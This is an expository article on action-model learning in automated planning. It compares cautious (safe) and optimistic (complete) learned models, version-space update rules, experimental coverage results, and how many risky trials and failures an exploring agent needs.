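# Combining cautious and optimistic learned planning models: safety, coverage and the risk of exploration

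## Learned action models and the two ways they can be wrong

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can find a sequence of actions leading from its current situation to a goal. The program that searches for this sequence, called a planner, uses an action model, which lists the agent's actions, the conditions under which each one works and the changes it causes. People usually write these models by hand in formal languages such as PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language). This work is often tedious and typically requires domain experts, who are not always available (Watted et al., 2026). Action model learning instead tries to infer the model from records of actions and their results.

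Experience is rarely enough to determine every rule, so a learned model can allow actions that will not work and forbid actions that would. Some recent systems therefore keep two learned models, one cautious and one optimistic.

### States, actions and plans

Suppose a robot arm at a workbench must grasp a cup. A state fully describes the bench at one moment by listing which facts hold and which do not. In this example there are five facts: the gripper is empty, the cup is within reach, the cup is full, the lamp is on, and the gripper holds the cup. A literal is a fact or its negation, so "the cup is full" and "the cup is not full" are both literals, and every state contains exactly one of them. Five facts give 32 combinations, but some never occur, such as an empty gripper that holds the cup.

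An action has preconditions and effects, and both are sets of literals. The preconditions must all hold when the agent attempts the action. The effects hold afterwards, and facts that the effects don't cover stay as they were. For grasping the cup, the true preconditions are that the gripper is empty and the cup is within reach; the effects are that the gripper holds the cup and is no longer empty. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when the agent reaches it, and the final state satisfies the goal.

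A lifted action is one rule with blanks in it, such as "grasp x", where x can be any object. Filling the blanks with particular objects gives a grounded action, such as "grasp the blue cup". On a bench with 30 objects, a single lifted action with three blanks has up to 27,000 grounded versions. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, point out that a grounded model learned in a world of eight blocks is no use in a world of nine, whereas a lifted one carries over. Lifted models assume that an action's preconditions mention only the objects that fill its blanks, or general facts such as the lamp being on. If grasping the cup depended on the position of an object that the action does not name, no lifted rule of this kind could express it.

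### Learning from trials

An agent learns an action model from observed steps, each consisting of the state before an action, the action itself and the state after it. A trial succeeds if the action works and changes the state accordingly, and fails if the action cannot be carried out. In *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) make the usual simplifying assumption that a failed action leaves the state unchanged and that the agent notices the failure. This assumption may not hold for physical machines, since a robot arm that misjudges a grasp may knock the cup over. A successful trial shows that all the action's preconditions held, while a failed one shows only that at least one did not.

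Offline learning starts from a fixed set of recordings, perhaps made while a person steered a robot arm, and the learner has no influence on what they contain. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) addresses settings where a failed action is unacceptable or where the agent could not replan after one. Its example is a team of nanoscale robots delivering a drug inside a human body. Such an agent cannot experiment, so it must learn from records of plans that worked.

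In online learning, the agent collects evidence by acting, so it can choose which actions to try, and it will sometimes try actions that the environment rejects. For instance, the algorithm in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) picks the action whose outcome its current hypotheses disagree about most.

### Too permissive, too strict

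Suppose the arm's learned rule for grasping lacks the precondition that the gripper is empty. Asked to put a cup and a spoon in a box, a planner may return a plan that grasps the cup and then grasps the spoon without letting go of the cup. The plan is valid under the learned model but fails at the second step. Now suppose the rule instead has an extra precondition, that the cup is full. Asked to move an empty cup, the planner reports that there is no plan, even though the arm could grasp the cup. *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* (Mordoch, Juba and Stern, 2023) calls the first danger the safety risk and the second the completeness risk. A model can have both if one action lacks a necessary precondition and another has an unnecessary one.

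An overly optimistic model's error shows up as soon as a plan fails, but an overly cautious model's error is harder to detect. If the planner finds no plan, we can't tell from its report alone whether the task is impossible or a learned rule is too cautious.

The definitions are simplest in terms of sets of steps. Let T(M) be the set of all steps (state before, action, state after) that a model M permits, and let R be the true model, the unknown one that actually governs the environment. Following Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*:

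- M is safe if T(M) ⊆ T(R). Every step that M permits works in reality, and leads to exactly the state that M predicts.
- M is complete if T(R) ⊆ T(M). Every step that works in reality is also among the steps that M permits.

Papers in this field also call a safe model "sound", "conservative" or "pessimistic". Since a plan is a chain of steps, any plan found with a safe model will work, and any plan that would work in reality is also a plan under a complete model. So if an exhaustive search of a complete model finds no plan, the task is impossible.

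Neither safety nor completeness is much use alone. A model that requires every literal and its negation before any action is trivially safe because it permits no steps. A model that permits every action everywhere, with every possible outcome, is trivially complete. The goal is a safe model that permits as many steps as possible, or a complete one that permits as few as possible. If the two permit the same steps, that set of steps is R. "Optimistic" is a looser term for a model that permits actions the evidence has not yet ruled out. Its plans may fail, and unless it is also complete, it may miss some steps that would have worked.

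"Safe" here means only that the actions can be carried out and lead to the states the model predicts. It does not cover whether those states are desirable, which is the responsibility of whoever set the goal.

A model can agree with all the recordings and still produce plans that fail. Juba and colleagues describe a model with correct effects and no preconditions. It is consistent with any recorded successful step, because a success can't show that a precondition is missing, but its plans can fail at any point. Many earlier learning algorithms guaranteed only consistency with the data.

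In experiments the usual yardstick is coverage, the share of test problems for which the planner finds a plan that works when executed:

coverage(M) = (test problems for which the planner, using M, returns a plan that solves the problem under R) ÷ (all test problems)

For their system NOAM, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues sorted the remaining problems into those the planner reported unsolvable, those on which it ran out of time, and those for which it returned a plan that did not work. Strict models tend to produce the first kind of failure and permissive models the last. A perfectly safe model can still be too unwieldy for a planner to search within the time limit. Theoretical work ignores this limit. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) counts a model as solving a problem if a planner that always finds a plan when there is one would succeed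 with it. A model guaranteed to solve a problem in this sense may therefore still fail to solve it in an experiment.

### The basic rule of safe learning

Stern and Juba learn a safe model of an action by first assuming that every literal is a precondition, then removing any literal that was false just before a successful trial. The learned effects are all the literals that changed from false to true in some successful trial. If s is the state before a successful trial and s′ is the state after it, the learned preconditions are the intersection of all the s, and the learned effects are the union of all the differences s′ \ s.

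Here are two successful grasps of the cup:

| Literal | Before trial 1 | Before trial 2 | In the safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gripper is empty | held | held | precondition |
| the cup is within reach | held | held | precondition |
| the cup is full | held | did not hold | struck out |
| the lamp is on | held | held | precondition |

The rule is safe because the true preconditions held before every success, so they all stay on the learned list, and any state that meets the learned list also meets the true one. But literals that happened to hold before every success also stay on the list, so the rule leaves solvable problems unsolved. In this example, the arm will not plan to grasp anything in the dark.

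The lamp example also shows why the safe model predicts effects correctly. The lamp was on before and after both trials, so we cannot tell from the recordings whether grasping switches it on. The safe model permits a grasp only when the lamp is already on, so its prediction that the lamp will be on afterwards is correct either way.

Stern and Juba give a similar example, in which a truck moves between three places and delivers a package. After one recorded delivery, the learned rule for driving from one place to the next requires the package to be in a particular spot, because it happened to be there during that drive. A second recording, with the package somewhere else, removes the requirement.

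Juba and colleagues prove that no algorithm can safely be less strict on the same evidence, at least among models consistent with the recorded successes. If a literal held before every success, it may be a real precondition, and a model that drops it may permit an action that fails. A lifted rule can be similarly ambiguous when one object fills two of its blanks. If the action makes some fact true of that object, the recording does not show which blank the effect belongs to. Their extended algorithm therefore permits the action only when every reading gives the same outcome.

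How much strictness remains in practice depends on how varied the recordings are. Juba and colleagues prove a bound on the number of recorded plans that suffice for the learned model to handle all but a fraction ε of new problems, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the new problems come from the same source as the old:

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · N + ln(1/δ))

N is the number of ways to attach the domain's facts to the parameters of its actions, and it does not depend on the number of objects. For a small truck-and-package domain N is 6, and setting both ε and δ to 5% gives 324 recorded plans. The experiments needed far fewer. On twelve benchmark domains from the International Planning Competition, the algorithm recovered the exact model from one recorded plan in eleven domains and from two plans in the twelfth, after between 1 and 72 observed steps.

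Those numbers are encouraging, but they come from domains that people had already written in the form the learner assumes, with a short list of relevant facts. A learner given hundreds of facts about a robot's surroundings would have many more accidental regularities to rule out, and recordings of one careful operator doing the same job in the same lighting would rule out few of them.

The guarantee also requires that actions always have the same effects in the same state, that the agent sees the whole state, and that preconditions are lists of literals that must all hold. Juba and colleagues consider this reasonable for video games or for warehouses with reliable sensors. If observations contain random errors, they expect safety to hold only with high probability. If the world itself is random and the observation error rates are unknown and differ from fact to fact, learning a safe model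 seems to be impossible. The basic theory doesn't cover a robot arm that drops one cup in fifty, although later work has extended safe learning to random effects, partly hidden states and effects that depend on conditions.

The rule creates a further difficulty for an agent that learns while acting. One successful grasp in the dark would remove the unnecessary lamp from the list, but an agent that acts only on its safe model never attempts one. Either someone else has to make the attempt, or the agent has to try a step it doesn't know to be safe and accept that it may fail. The agent can use an optimistic model to choose which steps are worth trying, and the evidence that gives the strict bound on the true model also gives a permissive one. OLAM, a system from 2021, and NOAM, from 2026, both keep rules of each kind and switch between them in different ways. The relative weight of the two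 risks depends on the application, as Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues remark, so each time the safe model yields no plan, the agent has to decide which model to plan with and which to act on.

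## How both models are built from the same observations

To build both models, Aineto and Scala use a version space, a machine learning idea that Tom Mitchell set out in 1982. A version space is the set of all hypotheses consistent with the evidence so far. Here each hypothesis is an action model, which is consistent with the evidence if it allows every successful trial, predicts its observed outcome, and rules out every failed trial. At the start, the version space contains every action model that the given facts and actions allow, and each trial removes the models it contradicts. One of the remaining models is the true one, but the learner doesn't know which.

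The set is usually far too large to write out. In Blocks, a standard test domain in which a robot hand stacks blocks, the rule for putting one block on another can mention nine facts. Nine facts give 18 literals, and any subset of them could be the list of preconditions, so this one action has 2^18 = 262,144 possible lists. VSLAM, Aineto and Scala's algorithm, stores only the single strictest list and the one or more most permissive lists that agree with the evidence. This is enough because if one list contains another, the longer list never permits a state that the shorter one forbids. A list therefore agrees with the evidence exactly when it lies between the strictest list and one of the most permissive lists.

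The learner can treat each action separately, since a trial gives information only about the action tried. It can also learn an action's preconditions and effects separately.

### Updating the preconditions

For one action, let P be the strictest list of preconditions and Q the collection of most permissive lists. A list p agrees with the evidence exactly when q ⊆ p ⊆ P for some q in Q. Before any trial, P contains every literal and its negation, so no state satisfies it, and Q contains only the empty list, which every state satisfies.

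After a success in state s:

- P becomes P ∩ s
- Q becomes { q ∈ Q : q ⊆ s }

The first line is Stern and Juba's rule, which removes every literal that was false before the action succeeded. The second line deletes any permissive list that would have forbidden the action in s, since the action worked there.

After a failure in state s:

- P stays as it is
- Q becomes { q ∈ Q : q ⊈ s } ∪ { q ∪ {l} : q ∈ Q, q ⊆ s, l ∈ P \ s }

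A failure shows that at least one precondition was false in s. A permissive list that already forbids s can stay. A list that permits s is too short, so the learner replaces it with several longer lists, each of which adds one literal from P that was false in s. Literals outside P can't be preconditions, because each was false before some success. Successes therefore help the optimistic model as well, by removing literals from P and so leaving fewer possible explanations for a failure.

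Failed trials don't change the safe model. The optimistic model improves little from successful trials alone, because until a trial fails, Q contains only the empty list and the model permits the action everywhere. Recordings of a skilled operator who never makes a mistake would therefore give a useful safe model but an optimistic model with no preconditions.

The failure rule can also leave redundant lists in Q, such as one that requires a clear object and a light when another requires only the light. *Learning Numeric Action Models with Anytime Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2026) keeps only the most permissive lists.

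### A grasping example with sixteen states

Suppose grasping has four candidate literals: the gripper is empty, the object is clear (nothing is on top of it), the light is on and the door is closed. Only the first two are true preconditions. If the four facts vary independently, there are 16 states, and the true model permits a grasp in four of them. The table shows both models over five trials. In each trial, any fact the table doesn't mention is the same as in the first success.

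| Trial | Safe model requires | States permitted by safe model | Optimistic model requires | States permitted by optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | every literal and its negation | 0 | nothing | 16 |
| success with all four true | empty, clear, light on, door closed | 1 | nothing | 16 |
| success with the light off | empty, clear, door closed | 2 | nothing | 16 |
| success with the door open | empty, clear | 4 | nothing | 16 |
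| failure with the object covered | empty, clear | 4 | clear | 8 |
| failure with the gripper full | empty, clear | 4 | empty, clear | 4 |

The safe model becomes correct after the three successes, and the optimistic model becomes correct after the two failures that follow. If the two failures had come straight after the first success, the optimistic model would have become correct while the safe model still permitted only one state.

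Both failures in the table are easy to interpret because only one candidate literal was false each time. If the agent instead fails right after the first success, with the object covered and the light off, either condition could be the cause, so Q holds two lists, one requiring a clear object and the other requiring the light. The optimistic model then permits a grasp if the object is clear or the light is on, which covers 12 of the 16 states. If a later grasp succeeds in the dark, the second list disappears and the model permits a grasp in 8 states.

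The learner gains even less information from a failure that comes before any success. The missing precondition could then be the opposite of any fact that held at the time, so the learner can rule out only the exact state in which the action failed, and 15 states remain.

### Updating the effects

A success also shows what the action changed. For the effects, the learner keeps a smallest set E, which starts empty, and a largest set F, which starts with every literal and its negation. After a success that leads from s to s′:

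- E becomes E ∪ (s′ \ s)
- F becomes F ∩ s′

E is the set of effects learned by Stern and Juba's rule. F contains the literals that were true after every success, since an effect can't be false after the action. A set of effects agrees with the evidence if it includes all of E and only literals from F. Failed attempts change neither set, because a refused action has no outcome to observe.

Suppose that grasping makes the gripper no longer empty and changes none of the other three facts. After the first success, E contains only "the gripper is not empty". F also contains the facts about the clear object, the light and the closed door, because all three held after the grasp. As with the lamp in the cup example, the grasp may or may not have caused them. These three possible effects leave 2^3 = 8 sets of effects that agree with the evidence.

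The successful grasp in the dark settles the question about the light, and the successful grasp with the door open settles the one about the door. No trial can show whether grasping would uncover a covered object, because a grasp never succeeds on one. This doesn't matter in practice, because the two remaining sets of effects give the same result wherever a grasp is possible.

### Why the strict bound gives the best safe model

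The safe model uses P as its preconditions and E as its effects. Juba and colleagues had already proved that no learner can safely be less strict given the same recorded successes. Aineto and Scala's proof starts from the version space and also covers evidence that includes failures.

If a learned model permits a step that some model in the version space V forbids, the step could fail, because the model that forbids it could be the true one. A model that is guaranteed to be safe can therefore permit only the steps that every model in V permits. The best possible safe model permits exactly the intersection of the sets T(M) for all M in V.

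The model built from P and E permits exactly the steps that all members of V share. It agrees with the evidence, so it is itself a member of V and permits every shared step. It also permits no others. Every consistent list of preconditions lies within P, so if P holds in some state, every consistent model permits the action there. The models may still disagree about effects, and Aineto and Scala handle this with a lemma about literals in F but not in E. Such a literal was true after every success and never changed from false to true, so it was also true before every success and is therefore in P. As with the lamp, the literal is already true whenever P holds, so it makes no difference whether a model lists it as an effect.

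### Why the best complete model is harder to plan with

By the same reasoning, a complete model must permit every step that at least one consistent model permits, because that model could be the true one. The tightest complete model permits the union of the sets T(M) for all M in V. Unlike the intersection, the union usually doesn't fit the ordinary format for action models, in which each action has one list of preconditions and one set of effects.

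The first difficulty is that a single list of required literals cannot always express the preconditions. After the ambiguous failure above, the union permits a grasp if the object is clear or the light is on, which is true in 12 of the 16 states. The only list that covers all 12 is the empty one, which permits all 16, including the state where the grasp just failed. The complete model therefore needs alternative lists of preconditions, and it permits the action if any list in Q holds.

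The second difficulty is with effects. Different consistent models can predict different outcomes for the same action in the same state. The complete model has to include all of these outcomes, so its actions are non-deterministic. For preconditions, the extreme lists in Q are enough, because any state that satisfies a longer list also satisfies a shorter one within it. But a larger set of effects leads to a different state, so the complete model has to include every set between E and F.

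After the first successful grasp, for example, the complete model permits the action in 16 states but contains 54 steps. The gripper can be empty or full beforehand, and each of the other three facts can stay true, stay false or change from false to true, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54. The true model has four steps and the safe model has one. The complete model shrinks to 24 steps after the third success, then to 8 and 4 after the two failures.

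Most planners can't use such a model directly. One workaround is to split each action into ordinary actions, with one copy for each combination of precondition list and set of effects. After the ambiguous failure, Q has two precondition lists and there are still eight possible sets of effects, so one grasp becomes 16 actions. If ten effects were unresolved, each list would need 1,024 copies. The planner can choose any copy, so a plan may depend on a grasp that also switches on the light.

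Requiring the plan to work under every outcome would avoid this reliance on luck, but the planner could then reject plans that would work in reality, and failing to find a plan would no longer prove that the task is impossible.

In pablocopete's *ASCAL*, an open-source version of the algorithm, the full complete model is one of several options, and the documentation warns that it can be large. Another option keeps one action per precondition list, which makes planning faster, but according to the documentation the model is then no longer complete. Leaving out effects can lose real plans. For example, in a model where grasping in the dark always switches on the light, there is no one-step plan for picking up the object and leaving the light off, even though a single real grasp could do that.

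An agent can resolve some of its uncertainty by acting. In *Planning with Uncertain Action Models*, Percassi, Saetti and Scala (2026) study agents that don't know an action's effect until they first execute it, after which the effect is fixed. They prove that planning in this setting is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as ordinary planning, even though there can be exponentially many possible models. The proof translates the problem into an ordinary planning problem of manageable size.

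A complete model also allows plans that no single consistent model would allow. After the ambiguous failure, it permits grasping a covered object in the light and a clear object in the dark. The first grasp can succeed only if light is the sole precondition, and the second only if a clear object is. So at least one of them must fail, but a plan may contain both.

The grasp in the dark will fail again if the darkness caused the earlier failure, and the grasp of the covered object will fail if the cover caused it.

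This also happens in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) studies agents that don't know which actions are available in each state. One of its methods keeps an action whenever some rule that still fits the evidence would allow it. This takes a single planning pass, whereas finding the best single rule could require planning separately for each one. But different rules may justify different actions, so the agent may plan with a model that no single rule produces. Its estimate of the achievable reward is never lower than the best estimate under any one consistent rule, and may be higher.

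A complete model can help to judge the safe model's plans even when its own plans fail. Every plan that works in reality also works under the complete model, so the shortest plan under the complete model can't be longer than the shortest real one. If the safe model gives a plan of nine steps and the shortest plan under the complete model has seven, the safe plan is at most two steps longer than necessary. Aineto and Scala mention this use as future work.

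### Convergence and collapse

Learning is finished when the bounds meet. If P is the only list in Q, it is the true list of preconditions, and if E equals F, they are the true effects. Stern and Juba's algorithm keeps only the strict bound, so it can't determine whether a literal still on its list is a real precondition or just happened to hold every time.

In the grasping example, the preconditions converge after the fifth trial, but the effects never do, because F will always contain "the object is clear". The safe and complete models nevertheless allow the same four steps. A program that waited for E to equal F would never stop looking for more evidence.

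In their 2026 paper, Aineto and Scala extend the method to numeric conditions, such as a minimum amount of fuel. The user supplies the kinds of inequality that may matter, and the learner finds the limits. If a truck drove successfully with 40 litres and was unable to start with 10, the safe model requires at least 40 and the optimistic model puts the limit at 10. Each further trial between those two amounts moves one of the limits, but a gap can remain after any finite number of trials. NOAM also learns an optimistic model with numeric conditions, by a different method.

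The version space can also become empty, which Aineto and Scala call collapse. This happens when no model of the assumed form fits the evidence, either because an observation was wrong or because the true model has a different form. Suppose the grasp needs light, which can come from the lamp or through the open door. The agent succeeds once with the lamp on and the door closed, and once with the lamp off and the door open. The learner removes both "lamp on" and "door open" from the possible preconditions, so the safe model now permits a grasp with the lamp off and the door closed. That grasp fails, and since the safe model permitted it, no consistent list of preconditions is left. The agent discovers the wrong assumption only after the supposedly safe model has led it into a failure.

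Errors in the observations can go unnoticed for longer. Suppose that after the first success the object slips from the gripper during a grasp in the dark, and the learner records an ordinary failure. The light was the only candidate literal that was false, so the optimistic model now requires it. A successful grasp in the dark would expose the mistake, but neither model now lets the agent try one. A false success is more dangerous. If a faulty sensor reports that the agent grasped a covered object, the learner removes "the object is clear" from P, and the safe model becomes unsafe because it can permit grasps of covered objects.

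VSLAM can detect a collapse but cannot repair one. Other methods make weaker assumptions. The algorithm in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* adds hypotheses as it learns and tolerates noisy observations. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) allows an action's effects to be random, as long as each action has only a few possible sets of effects. Earlier work had assumed that each fact changes independently of the others, which would poorly describe a dropped cup that both leaves the gripper and breaks.

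### How the two models compare as evidence grows

Aineto and Scala tested both models on four domains from the International Planning Competition: Blocks, Driverlog (drivers and trucks deliver packages), Miconic (a lift carries passengers) and Satellite (satellites take images). They generated 20 random problems for each domain, solved them with an existing planner and recorded every step of the plans as a successful trial. For failed trials, they picked random actions that were impossible in states the plans passed through.

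The original domains were too easy. After the second problem there were hardly any new kinds of successful step to learn from, and all the methods performed the same. Aineto and Scala therefore gave the actions extra parameters, which produced 10 to 30 times as many distinct successful steps. With more parameters, a rule could mention more facts, so there were more accidental regularities to eliminate.

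| Domain | Actions | Most parameters per action | Successes | Failures | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 4 | 3 | 66 | 882 | 13.4 |
| Driverlog | 6 | 8 | 169 | 903 | 5.3 |
| Miconic | 4 | 4 | 138 | 381 | 2.8 |
| Satellite | 5 | 8 | 64 | 166 | 2.6 |

Half of the trials served for learning and half for testing. In the test, each model had to classify trials as possible or impossible, and the score was F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the trials a model accepts that really were successes, and recall is the share of the real successes that it accepts:

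F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A safe model always has a precision of 1 and a complete model always has a recall of 1, so each can fall below 1 on only one of the two measures. Aineto and Scala also varied the number of failures given to the learner for each success, from one to ten in Blocks, one to five in Driverlog and one to three in the other two domains.

The complete model generally scored higher at first, but the safe model overtook it as successes accumulated. The safe model did better in Blocks, and the complete model did better in Miconic and Satellite. Aineto and Scala's explanation is that where most attempts fail, the true preconditions are strict and so closer to the safe model.

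A complete model that has learned nothing accepts every trial, so its precision equals the share of successes in the test set. If that share is the same as in the full set of trials, the model's F1 is about 0.13 in Blocks and 0.44 in Satellite. A safe model that has learned nothing accepts no trials and scores 0. The scoring and the mix of test trials therefore probably also explain part of the complete model's early lead and its weak start in Blocks.

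The experiment also included FAMA, an earlier algorithm that returns one model consistent with the evidence but doesn't guarantee that it is safe or complete. FAMA did best in Blocks, where it correctly assumed that preconditions contain no negated facts. Under that assumption, only the true model soon remained consistent with the evidence. In Miconic, FAMA's score rose and fell as evidence accumulated, whereas the scores of the safe and complete models only improved. In the other two domains, FAMA ran out of memory.

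The comparison supports keeping both models, but it is weak evidence of how many problems either would solve. One wrong step makes a whole plan fail, so a complete model with a respectable F1 may still produce mostly failing plans. A safe model with low recall may do well if it permits the steps the task needs. The learner was also given up to ten failed attempts for every success, whereas an agent in the world would have had to make those attempts itself.

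## What a risky trial teaches and how many failures learning takes

An agent that learns from its own failures has to choose its trials carefully, because some can't teach it anything. The number of failures it needs depends heavily on what it has already seen.

### Why safe plans teach nothing

An agent that only follows plans from its best safe model never learns more about how its actions work. This follows from Aineto and Scala's theorem that the best safe model permits exactly the steps that every consistent model permits. Observing such a step contradicts none of these models, so the version space stays the same.

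The update rules lead to the same conclusion. When the agent acts in a state s that satisfies P, the set P ∩ s equals P. Every list in Q is contained in P, so none is removed. The action changes only literals that are already in E, and every literal in F is still true afterwards.

Mordoch and colleagues call the actions in safe plans non-informative by definition, and their tests of NOAM include an example. In a Minecraft task, crafting sticks adds four sticks to the inventory. The training episodes included this action only when the inventory held no sticks, so "add four" and "set the number to four" fitted the data equally well. The safe model permits the action only in that same situation, where both rules give four, so the agent could never learn from safe plans which rule is right. To find out, it would have to craft sticks while already holding at least one.

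The results from Mordoch and colleagues also show that preferring safe plans can mean learning less. They compared NOAM, which uses a safe plan whenever it finds one, with a variant that planned only with the optimistic model. The variant solved more training problems in two of nine domains, Rovers (66% against 56%) and Satellite (44% against 40%). They traced the difference to problems that NOAM solved with safe plans, while the variant used optimistic plans and learned from steps whose outcomes were uncertain. Rovers is weaker evidence for this, because NOAM also improved there, to 67%, when it explored at random. The full NOAM did better than the variant in the other seven domains.

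The no-learning result needs four conditions: an action always has the same effects in the same state, the agent records outcomes without error, it sees the whole state, and the true model has the assumed form. If a gripper drops one cup in fifty, every further grasp improves the estimate of the drop rate. If the records contain errors, repeating a step can expose one. If part of the state is hidden, a routine step may help the agent infer a fact it can't see. If the true model has a different form, a supposedly safe step can fail, as in the earlier example where a grasp needs light from either the lamp or the door.

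Under the four conditions, a trial is informative exactly when the consistent models disagree about its outcome. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) builds a theory of learning on this distinction. Its learner must either predict an outcome accurately or answer "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it sees the true outcome. The simplest such learner keeps the version space and predicts only when all the hypotheses in it agree. Each "I don't know" means that at least two hypotheses disagree, so the observed outcome eliminates at least one. If this learner starts with |H| hypotheses, it therefore answers "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

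"Knows What It Knows" gives the example of a bar with n regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker. Each time the owner is unsure, seeing the outcome rules out at least one of those pairs, so the owner will be unsure at most 89 times. An agent learning action rules is in the same position. It can already predict every step of a safe plan, so it learns only from trials whose outcome it can't predict.

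### What successes and failures add

A risky trial that succeeds always widens the safe model, because it removes at least one literal from P. A failed trial leaves P unchanged and can only narrow the optimistic model.

For NOAM, Mordoch and colleagues proved that the same holds for numeric preconditions, provided that these are linear inequalities that must all be satisfied. Their Theorem 1 shows that the convex hull of the successes, which is the smallest convex region containing them, is a safe precondition. It also shows that no safe precondition permits any state outside the hull, even when the learner knows about failures.

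Suppose a robot arm can lift an object only if the battery has enough charge for the weight. It has lifted 1 kg at 40% charge, 1 kg at 80% and 3 kg at 80%. On a graph of charge against weight, these three points form a triangle. The arm has never tried lifting 1.5 kg at 60%, but the safe model permits it because that point lies inside the triangle. The model doesn't permit 2.5 kg at 60%, which lies outside.

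The triangle is safe because linear inequalities that must all hold define a region without dents or holes, so if the true region contains the three successes, it contains the whole triangle. The triangle could also be the whole true region, since linear inequalities can describe it and it contains no failures. Any rule that permits a point outside it might therefore permit a lift that fails.

If the arm now tries 2.5 kg at 60% and fails, the triangle doesn't change, but the failure rules out some other lifts. Lifting 3 kg at 50% must also fail, because if it worked, 2.5 kg at 60% would lie between successful points and would have worked too. NOAM uses this inference to avoid trials that are certain to fail.

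After one success the safe region is a single point, and with d independent quantities it has no volume until there are at least d + 1 successes. The theorem also assumes that the true region has no gaps. If the arm worked in cold rooms and hot rooms but not at temperatures in between, the hull would include lifts that fail.

### Counting trials and failures

The counts below of how many failures it takes to learn an action's preconditions are simple deductions from the update rules, not published theorems. Suppose the agent has seen the action succeed once and n literals are still candidate preconditions, of which k are real, though the agent doesn't know k. If the facts vary independently, the safe model permits the action in one of every 2^n states, and the true model permits it in one of every 2^k.

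The most careful method tests one candidate at a time. The agent reaches a state in which one candidate is false and all the others are true, and then tries the action. If the action works, the candidate was accidental, and removing it doubles the number of states the safe model permits. If the action fails, the candidate is real, because nothing else could have caused the failure. If k of the n candidates are real, the agent has k failures and n − k successes, after which both models match the true one.

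| Candidates (n) | Real preconditions (k) | Share of states permitted at the start | Trials | Failures | Share permitted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 in 8 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 3 | 1 in 8 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |

The first row is the earlier grasping example. In the second and third rows, extra irrelevant facts lead to more trials but no more failures. An action with many real preconditions is harder to learn, and the agent gains less from learning it.

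No method can reach certainty with fewer than k failures. Every success satisfies a list that contains all the real preconditions except one, say that the gripper is empty, so successes can never rule that list out. Only a failure can, and only if the gripper was full and all the other real preconditions held. Exactly one real precondition is false in such a failure, so the same failure can't rule out the shorter lists for two preconditions. The agent therefore needs a separate failure for each of the k preconditions, and testing one candidate at a time needs no more than that.

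This minimum applies only if the agent must be certain, and it may not need to be. In the grasping example, the safe model was already correct after three successes and no failures, although the agent couldn't know that. An agent with a task to do can stop testing as soon as its safe model solves the task. If it has to grasp a cup in the dark, it needs to test only whether the light matters. Even an agent that tests candidate preconditions in random order should see its first success soon. If k of the n candidates are real preconditions, the expected number of failures before the first success is k/(n − k + 1), which is 3/8 for ten candidates and three real preconditions.

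The share of states permitted is also only a rough guide to coverage. If every task takes place in a lit room, dropping the requirement that the light be on doesn't help to solve any of them. A single literal that blocks a step in most plans may matter more than all the others together.

### Testing several candidates at once

An agent can save trials by testing an action when several candidate preconditions are false. If the action still works, the agent can rule them all out. If it fails, at least one is a real precondition, but the agent doesn't know which.

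Suppose there are eight candidates and one real precondition. The agent first tries the action with all eight false, and the action fails. It then makes only half of the candidates false. If the action succeeds, the agent rules out that half. If it fails, the real precondition is in that half. The agent keeps halving the remaining candidates until it finds the real precondition. If some candidates are still untested, a last trial makes them all false while the real precondition holds. This method takes four or five trials instead of eight. But it causes between one and four failures, depending on where the real precondition falls in the order, and 2.5 on average. Testing the candidates one at a time would have caused one.

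The saving grows with the number of irrelevant facts. With 100 candidates and three real preconditions, there are 161,700 possible sets of three. Each trial has only two outcomes, so no method can always find the right set in fewer than 18 trials. Testing the candidates one at a time takes 100 trials, but clever grouping can get fairly close to 18.

Testing several candidates at once can speed up learning, but it makes failure more likely. Suppose three of ten candidate literals are real conditions, with every set of three equally likely. Testing one candidate succeeds 70% of the time and rules out 0.7 candidates on average. Testing two succeeds 47% of the time and rules out 0.93, while testing three succeeds 29% of the time and rules out 0.88. In a simulator, where failures waste little more than time, the agent should test in groups. A robot that may break something when it fails should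 usually test one candidate at a time, though this takes longer.

All of these counts assume that the agent can reach the states it wants to test. Some of those states don't exist. If a cup is the only object the gripper can hold, "the gripper is empty" and "the gripper is not holding the cup" are always both true or both false, so no trial can separate them. This does no harm, because a rule that requires either one permits the same real states. It is worse if the state exists but the agent can't reach it. A robot that can't turn off the light may never find out whether a grasp needs the light on.

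Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern's *Efficient Learning of Action Models for Planning* studies an agent that chooses its own experiments. The agent stops learning when it can't reach any state in which its model predicts two different outcomes. Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern have to assume that the agent can return from any state it reaches, which excludes trials that cannot be undone.

### Before the first success

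One success is a lot to assume. Without it, any fact might have to be true for a trial to succeed, or false, or might not matter. If a machine has ten switches and starts only when all ten are in the right position, there are 1,024 combinations, and each failure rules out just one. The agent may need as many as 1,024 attempts, and on average about half that many. In general, an agent facing this cold-start problem with n relevant facts may have to try 2^n combinations before anything works.

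The problem is milder when only a few facts matter. If the machine depends on three of the ten switches, one random setting in eight will start it, however many irrelevant switches there are. The chance that 50 random settings all fail is about 1 in 800. But the agent must be able to set the switches at random, and a robot usually can't choose its whole situation like that.

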